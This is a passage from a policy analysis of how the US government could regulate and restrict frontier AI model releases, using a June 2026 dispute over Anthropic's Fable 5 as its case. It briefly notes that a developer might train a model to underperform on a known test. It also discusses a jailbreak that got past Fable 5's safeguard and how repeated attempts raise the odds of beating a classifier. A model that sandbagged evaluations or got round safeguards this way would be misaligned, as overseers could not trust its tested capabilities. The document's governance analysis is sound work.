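Officials may also have evidence they cannot publish. Suppose the National Security Agency finds that a model can defeat a particular kind of firewall. Explaining this publicly could help attackers find the weakness, or could reveal what American intelligence agencies can do. Even a published test would show, through its choice of tasks, which attacks officials fear.

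A government can publish its criteria and keep its evidence secret. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to demand documents and evaluate models. American officials could announce that they will license models able to break into a well-defended network unaided, without disclosing the exact test tasks. Some decisions would still depend on facts that the developer never sees, and a judge or another outsider would have to check the agency's work in those cases.

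Thresholds also become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in four to seven months. If so, officials would need to revise a capability threshold about twice a year to keep it aimed at unusually dangerous models. Ordinary rulemaking is rarely that fast, and the controls on intrusion software, for example, were long delayed.

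An agency can move faster than that by issuing an interim final rule, as Commerce did for the November chip restrictions (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It could also set a date for reviewing each threshold. Unwritten standards become outdated too, and companies cannot tell when officials have changed them.

Finally, a published threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Under China's draft, a company could avoid the parameter threshold by making a model slightly smaller, with almost no loss of capability. This is a strong objection to thresholds based on parameter counts or training compute. It is weaker against direct tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer that keeps its model below a real danger level has done what the rule was meant to achieve. Even so, a developer might train a model to do badly on a test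 it knows. Companies also adapt to unwritten standards, mainly by building relationships with the officials who apply them.

### When a published rule is a bad one

The AI Diffusion Rule had much of what critics would ask for in 2026. It was public and applied to every developer, yet technology companies attacked it as burdensome and many European governments resented how it treated their countries. A year later, people from the same industry complained about uncertainty, and European politicians about losing access overnight.

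These positions can be consistent, since a company may want a rule and still think a particular one is too strict. But some of the support for rules in 2026 probably reflected a desire for fewer restrictions, and it may shrink once a proposed rule imposes its own burdens.

The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, which Moussouris helped renegotiate, are an older example. They were worded too broadly despite being published, but publication let security companies object before the American version took effect. In June 2026 they could object only after the models were offline.

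### General criteria with a temporary emergency power

Many critics of the June order accept that the government should be able to stop a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order the worst version of a licensing system but says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block deployment, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Conner suggests that Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

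A system of this kind would have published criteria for ordinary cases and a narrow emergency power for threats that the criteria missed. It would answer some of the objections to each approach better than others:

| Objection | How far it survives |
|---|---|
| Threats appear faster than rules | Hardly at all, because officials could act the same day |
| Companies cannot plan | Only for emergencies |
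| Thresholds go stale | Partly. Officials could restrict a model the criteria missed, but they would still have to update the criteria |
| Developers stay just under the line | Partly, for the same reason |
| Evidence may be classified | Partly. A court could review it privately, but the public could not |
| Officials may punish or favor a company | Largely, until someone reviews the decision |

A 30-day limit on emergency powers would have allowed the entire June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. A time limit matters mainly when officials want to extend a restriction, and even then they may renew it, as presidents long did with the emergency powers behind export controls.

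Requiring an outside assessment would not be enough either. Amodei's proposal depends on third-party assessment, but as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observes, the June order apparently relied on one, from an Amazon researcher. The government had no way to test that assessment before acting on it. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* called for companies to have "appropriate time" to fix a problem before enforcement. That suits most flaws but conflicts with any power meant for real emergencies.

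Published criteria are also of limited use if too few experts can run the tests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new hacking benchmark, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

The objection about informal pressure still holds almost entirely. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka expects officials to be tempted to reuse a tool that works faster than a court's temporary restraining order. Michael has said publicly that export controls are an appropriate way to keep companies in line. If a formal emergency power exists, companies will treat a quiet request from the White House as backed by that power, whether or not officials could meet the legal test for using it.

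### Opponents of controls under either approach

Some critics would object to a well-written rule as much as to a private letter. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a hosted model has no serial number or warehouse to inspect. A foreign user can hide their location with a VPN, and an American can forward the model's answers abroad, so leaks are likely however clearly the rule is worded. But R Street's claim is too strong, because a provider's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic cut off everyone within hours, though it could not separate foreigners from Americans.

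The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, objects to export controls on software on free expression grounds. It considers them "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and argues that people need access to the best tools in order to speak. But it accepts that AI's cybersecurity risks may justify limited and evenhanded rules, so its position counts more against using export law than against rules in general.

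The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about any system in which the government approves models before release. Officials who can hold up a developer's revenue by withholding approval can demand concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say. Published criteria would reduce this risk by limiting the reasons for a refusal, but a developer losing money every week may still accept an improper demand rather than wait for a court to reject it.

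## What a risk-based rule would need to contain

On June 18, 2026, two Democrats in Congress, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions about the order against Anthropic. The questions make a good outline of what a published rule would have to settle. The table groups the questions from the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published.

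| What the members asked | Questions | What a rule would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws Commerce relied on, and whether it followed their procedures | 1–2 | Legal authority and process |
| What facts and technical tests supported the finding of risk, and who prepared them | 3–4 | The evidence needed and who tests it |
| Whether other public models have the same ability, and whether Commerce judged them all by one standard | 5 | The trigger |
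| When officials first raised concerns, and whether Anthropic got the facts and a chance to fix the problem | 6–7 | Notice and time to fix |
| What would end the restriction or earn a license, how soon, and who decides | 8–11 | Remedies, deadlines and a way out |
| Whether other developers would get similar letters, or Commerce would write a general rule | 12 | Who must comply |

The members offered to hold a classified roundtable, so Lutnick could have answered them without publishing sensitive details.

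### Capability and marginal risk

Question 5 matters most, because the reach of any rule depends on whether officials compare a model with the alternatives. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests. Under a capability test, officials restrict a model if it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as chaining software flaws into a working attack. Under a marginal-risk test, they restrict it only if it materially adds to what adversaries can already do.

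The second test amounts to a comparison. Officials restrict a model when:

probability of diversion × added harm > cost of restriction

Diversion means that a hostile user gets the ability. Added harm is the damage that user could then do, minus what the same user could do with the best alternative. The control's drawbacks include lost sales and the flaws that defenders fail to fix while they lack the model.

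Suppose a restriction would cost $100 million a month. The other figures below are also invented.

| Model | Harm it makes possible | Harm possible with the best alternative | Probability of diversion in a month | Expected added harm | Marginal-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $1 billion | 5% | $450 million | Restrict |
| B | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | 5% | $25 million | Leave alone |
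| A, with strict customer checks | $10 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $90 million | Leave alone |

A capability test would restrict all three, since each can do the same dangerous thing.

Supporters of the marginal-risk test argue that restricting a widely available ability hurts American companies and their allies while denying adversaries little. But Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability test too easily, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model provides a new ability, they may act too late.

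That is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but the marginal-risk test already allows this, because officials multiply the harm by a probability and can count permanent harm as larger than temporary harm. The capability test has a practical advantage because officials only have to examine one model. To estimate marginal risk, they also need current knowledge of every serious alternative in the world. Hoefer doubts that agencies have this knowledge and expects them to drift toward the capability test because it is easier to run.

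The comparison also has to count only the diversion that a restriction would prevent. If half of the hostile users would get access through American accounts anyway, a ban on foreign users would produce only half the benefit.

It is difficult to choose which alternatives a model should be compared with. If two American companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could argue that its model added no danger beyond the other's, and neither would face a restriction. A rule can avoid this by counting only alternatives that the government could not also restrict, such as published weights and models hosted abroad. By that standard, the availability of GPT-5.5 would not be a reason to leave Fable 5 unrestricted, but the availability of the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 might be.

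Five weeks after the letter, Obernolte and Franklin sponsored a bill that takes a similar but stricter approach. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information that the public can already get is excluded from the risk only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer could therefore point to a textbook but apparently not to a Chinese model. This prevents companies from using one another's models as an excuse, but officials might also restrict an American model for information that any foreigner can get from published weights.

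### A screen to decide which models officials examine

Officials cannot run a full risk assessment on every model, so most proposals begin with a simpler screen. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the withdrawn US list entry and China's draft. Amodei also proposed a computing threshold, according to a summary by Fudan University.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts computing power as a way to screen models, but not as a definition of danger. De Mooy would combine it with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for changes after training, incident reports, and consideration of how the developer releases the model. The tests could stay secret. De Mooy cites the old encryption rules as a precedent, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment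 methods classified.

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects to this restriction because training methods keep getting more efficient. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated benchmarks.

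The schedule for revising the threshold is also slow. Officials would have to review it at least every two years, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. A threshold based on abilities would need a review about twice a year and a shorter delay to keep pace with open-weight models. Companies would then have less certainty, but they could still check the current threshold before a release.

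### What evaluators can measure today

Government testers can measure hacking ability fairly well. The British and American comparison of Kimi K3 with the leading US models comes close to what a marginal-risk test needs, because it shows how much capability a closed model offers beyond an open one. CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations, according to Rasser, and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Hoefer concludes that the government can already assess capability and mainly lacks a published standard that links particular findings to particular restrictions.

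Small tests can still mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the Mythos preview and GPT-5.5 only ten runs each on a simulated attack. To reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent, testers would need about 300 runs of each model. The institute put the cost of a similar test with Claude Opus 4.6 at an estimated $85 a run. At that price, 300 runs would cost roughly $25,000 per model, which a government considering a worldwide restriction can afford.

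Other dangers are much harder to test for. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control over a model or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan adds that experts have not agreed on how to measure even the risks from hacking and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Tests of safeguards give weaker evidence than tests of ability. When testers fail to find a jailbreak, this shows that one is hard to find, but one may still exist, as the Amazon report showed after Fable 5's long testing.

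Laboratory tests also cannot measure the probability of diversion or the cost of a restriction. The probability depends on how well a provider checks its customers and on what intelligence agencies know about hostile services, and the cost depends on who uses the model and for what. Officials would have to estimate both, so a rule should require them to give ranges. If the lowest estimate of the expected harm exceeds the highest estimate of the cost, the case for a restriction is clear. If the ranges overlap, officials should look for a less costly remedy.

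### Which access and which users

A rule has to specify whether it covers weights, use of a hosted model, or only some of a model's answers. Under existing export law, the use of a hosted model probably isn't an export, and published weights are outside the regulations. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems because it does not rely on exports. It covers a developer's internal use of a model and its "deployment", which means making the model available to others to use, modify or copy.

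Under the marginal-risk test, the level of ability that triggers a restriction should be lower for publishing weights than for hosted use. Diversion is almost certain and permanent once weights are public, but the provider of a hosted model can limit it. However, a rule that restricts publication would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

An emergency order under the bill would also cover modified versions of a restricted model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that distilled the model on its own.

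Lutnick's order treated every foreign person alike, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could limit an order to particular people, purposes or means of access. Such limits would fit the risk better, since a hospital in Ottawa that the provider has checked is far less likely to pass on an ability than the holder of an anonymous account opened yesterday. A list of countries is useful where the danger comes from a particular government, but it does little to help assess individual customers elsewhere.

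Someone must also decide which users keep access during a restriction. De Mooy calls the list of approved organizations the least examined part of the current process and asks for published eligibility criteria. Without them, small companies and independent researchers have no standing to negotiate. The criteria might require a verified identity, a legitimate security purpose, and no ties to the intelligence services the government is worried about.

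Rasser suggests that allies first recognize one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only in the long term align their export controls. Ten governments already belong to a network on measuring AI, and Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Mutual recognition could spare a French company a second review for the American market. Allies would have reason to accept this only if they could see how the American review works, which they cannot do now.

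### Who tests, and how much safeguards count

The proposals conflict most directly over who should test a model:

- Amodei wants qualified third parties to test for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks, according to The Decoder.
- OpenAI's June blueprint, which Khan examines, assigns the main evaluation to CAISI.
- Rasser would build a new agency around CAISI and have it accredit several competing outside evaluators.
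- Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each choose and retain a private organization licensed by Commerce.

King argues that private verifiers would compete on quality, because developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones and Commerce could revoke the license of a careless one. Competition would probably make verifiers faster, but a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may also prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a license helps only if Commerce has its own experts who can recognize a bad assessment.

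Khan points out that private assessors make most sense when the government has too much work to do itself, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to private assessors once a market for them exists. That order seems sensible for deciding on restrictions, because officials need a result they can reproduce themselves.

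A risk-based rule would need government funding. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year. Rasser proposes funding the agency through Congress rather than industry fees and giving its leaders fixed, staggered terms, so that neither companies nor a new administration could easily control it.

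A rule should also specify how much credit a developer gets for its safeguards, whoever does the testing. In the marginal-risk test, good safeguards lower the probability of diversion. The FRONTIER Act allows for this, since Commerce could apply an order only while a specified safeguard is missing.

A rule should give a developer credit for its whole system of safeguards, including monitoring, and not for its classifier's score alone. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. But if each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider notices the repeated attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A classifier that is separate from the model should earn no credit against theft of the weights,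 because a thief can run the model without it.

### Notice and remedies short of a shutdown

The members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a first, provisional order. Officials could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but they would have to explain why in writing and let the company fix the problem promptly afterwards. This exception is necessary because attackers could use a serious jailbreak while the company and the government corresponded.

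Rasser proposes a 72-hour review for urgent claims. In that time, evaluators could check one specific claim against tests they had run before release, though they could not assess a whole model. They could then impose a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days.

The remedy should also match the problem. Rasser proposes four levels:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
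| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

De Mooy wants a closed list of outcomes too, from release without conditions to restriction under a named law. Officials would have to justify each decision in writing, citing published standards. Rasser's levels need such standards, because officials and developers could easily disagree about what "moderate" means. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help, but the government should not let developers alone decide how serious their own failures are.

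### Deadlines, published reasons and appeals

A deadline has little effect unless the rule specifies what happens when officials miss it. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

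De Mooy also wants release to be the default when time runs out, but would let the government continue a restriction if it names its legal authority and explains its reasons. This is better than automatic release or an indefinite wait. Officials could get one short extension, and the period would begin only after the developer had supplied the model and its test results.

The authors also want officials to publish their reasons. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes a formal approval system like the one for new drugs, but argues that it would improve on the present arrangement in one respect: officials would have to give public reasons that scientists and companies could criticize and appeal. De Mooy would let the government classify particular technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long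 it lasted or how it ended.

The FRONTIER Act would require only partial disclosure. Commerce would have to send each emergency order to Congress within three days, in unclassified form as far as possible, with a classified annex if needed. It would also have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. But it would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might not officially learn of a restriction during its first weeks.

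The bill's timetable for appeals is as follows:

1. Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lapses after at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must share the information it relied on, prove that it has adequate evidence, and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. If Commerce still considers the danger imminent, it may issue a final order. That order lapses after 90 days unless officials make a new finding based on current facts.
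4. The developer may challenge the final order in federal court in Washington.

A developer may also ask Commerce at any time to lift an order, and Commerce must answer within 14 days. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, which would have answered questions 8 and 9 in the letter.

These improve on a letter with no expiry date, but they would have come too late for the 18-day order in June. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, Commerce could have taken until day 30 to decide, and no court could have reviewed the order before then except on constitutional claims. The Secretary of Commerce, or an officer the Secretary had chosen, would also have held the hearing. De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority, and a quick review by a judge with access to the classified evidence would be one way to provide that.

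### How the proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft would have required covered developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). CAISI would have certified the auditors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call, and this provision drew the most opposition.

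| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | Power over a release | Limits on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | Frontier models, before release | A government agency and accredited evaluators | Four levels of remedy, up to an emergency order | 30-day review, written findings, court review; orders lapse if officials miss deadlines |
| Londoño, for Cato | Only those that pose significant risks | Left open | Only what Congress specifies | Public reasons, outside criticism and appeal |
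| De Mooy | Those that pass a public screen and have dangerous abilities | The government, using partly classified tests | A closed list of outcomes | Release by default at the deadline, and appeal to another authority |
| Amodei | Those above a computing threshold | Qualified third parties | The government may block or withdraw a model | Protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | The most capable | CAISI | None; CAISI recommends changes | Release allowed if CAISI misses its deadline |
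| Great American AI Act draft | Those of large frontier developers | Auditors certified by CAISI | Penalties and injunctions for breaking the rules | Commerce sets minimum standards by regulation |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Private organizations licensed by Commerce | Emergency orders | Expiry dates, a hearing and court review of final orders |

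The biggest disagreement is over who should have the power to stop a release. Amodei and Rasser would give it to the government, while OpenAI's blueprint left it with developers. OpenAI has since endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, although that bill would let Commerce suspend a model. Londoño accepts controls on significant risks but fears that any approval system would let officials punish companies they dislike. An emergency power limited to proven dangers would partly address this fear, because developers would not need permission for ordinary releases.

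Congress has not passed any of these bills. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Representative Trahan has since released a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. They compare it with two newer proposals:

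- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months.

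All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

### The June dispute under such a rule

If a rule combining the most workable of these parts had been in force before Anthropic released Fable 5, officials would have tested the model in advance. A credible report of a new danger would have triggered a 72-hour review, and officials could have restricted the model only if the added harm they expected from it outweighed the burden of the restriction. They would have had to choose the least burdensome remedy that worked, explain it in writing, and let it lapse after 30 days unless they had confirmed the danger.

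A risk-based rule would lead to very different results depending on which side's account of the events in June was accepted. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein recounts, while Anthropic said it exposed only minor flaws.

Some invented figures show how the rule would work. Suppose that hostile users with Mythos's full abilities could do an extra $10 billion in damage, that they have a 10 percent chance of getting those abilities through Fable 5 in a given month, and that suspending Fable 5 costs $300 million a month. On Anthropic's account, the added harm might be only $50 million, because other tools find the same flaws.

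| Step | If the government was right | If Anthropic was right |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report justify a 72-hour review? | Yes | Yes, because Amazon's researchers did get past a safeguard |
| What does the review find? | The method unlocks attacks that only Mythos could carry out | Minor flaws and one exploit that weaker models can also produce |
| Expected added harm in a month | $1 billion | $5 million |
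| Is a $300 million suspension justified? | Yes, unless a cheaper remedy works | No |
| Likely remedy for Fable 5 | Temporary restrictions for all public users until a new safeguard passes the same test | A patch and monitoring |
| Mythos 5 partners | Keep access, unless there is evidence against a particular one | Keep access |

The results are the same unless the review tests whether the method unlocks abilities that only Mythos has. Evaluators could have checked this by trying Amazon's method on tasks that Mythos 5 could complete and weaker models could not. If they had started when the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, they would have had until Monday afternoon, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials that Monday anyway.

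Officials would still have had to decide what to do over the weekend, before they had the answer. With these figures, suspending Fable 5 makes sense if they think the government's account has more than a 30 percent chance of being right, since 30 percent of $1 billion equals the monthly cost. Suppose Anthropic could instead send every security-related request to an older model, which would cost $30 million a month and prevent 80 percent of the harm. This measure would be worthwhile at a probability of only about 4 percent, so officials could adopt it on much weaker evidence than a suspension would require.

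The parties also disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. A duty to hand over the evidence with the first notice would have created a record of what the company knew and when. If Anthropic had received the details and refused to act, officials would have had good reason to go straight to a temporary order. If it had received only a verbal warning, the period for fixing the problem would not have started.

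Neither account supports the order Lutnick issued. A restriction should have covered everyone who used Fable 5 if the government's account is right, and nobody if Anthropic's is. An ordinary foreign customer had no more access to dangerous abilities than an American one.

The FRONTIER Act would probably allow an emergency order if the government's account is correct, because a model that gives attackers Mythos's abilities could plausibly contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. It would not allow an order under Anthropic's account, which involves only a few minor, known flaws that fall far short of that level. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any part of the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

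But Commerce could argue that diversion to foreign military intelligence, the risk Lutnick cited, is a different ground. It could then send another letter under the export rules, without a hearing or an expiry date. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the same procedure to any order that cuts off a hosted model for national security reasons, whichever law the government cites.
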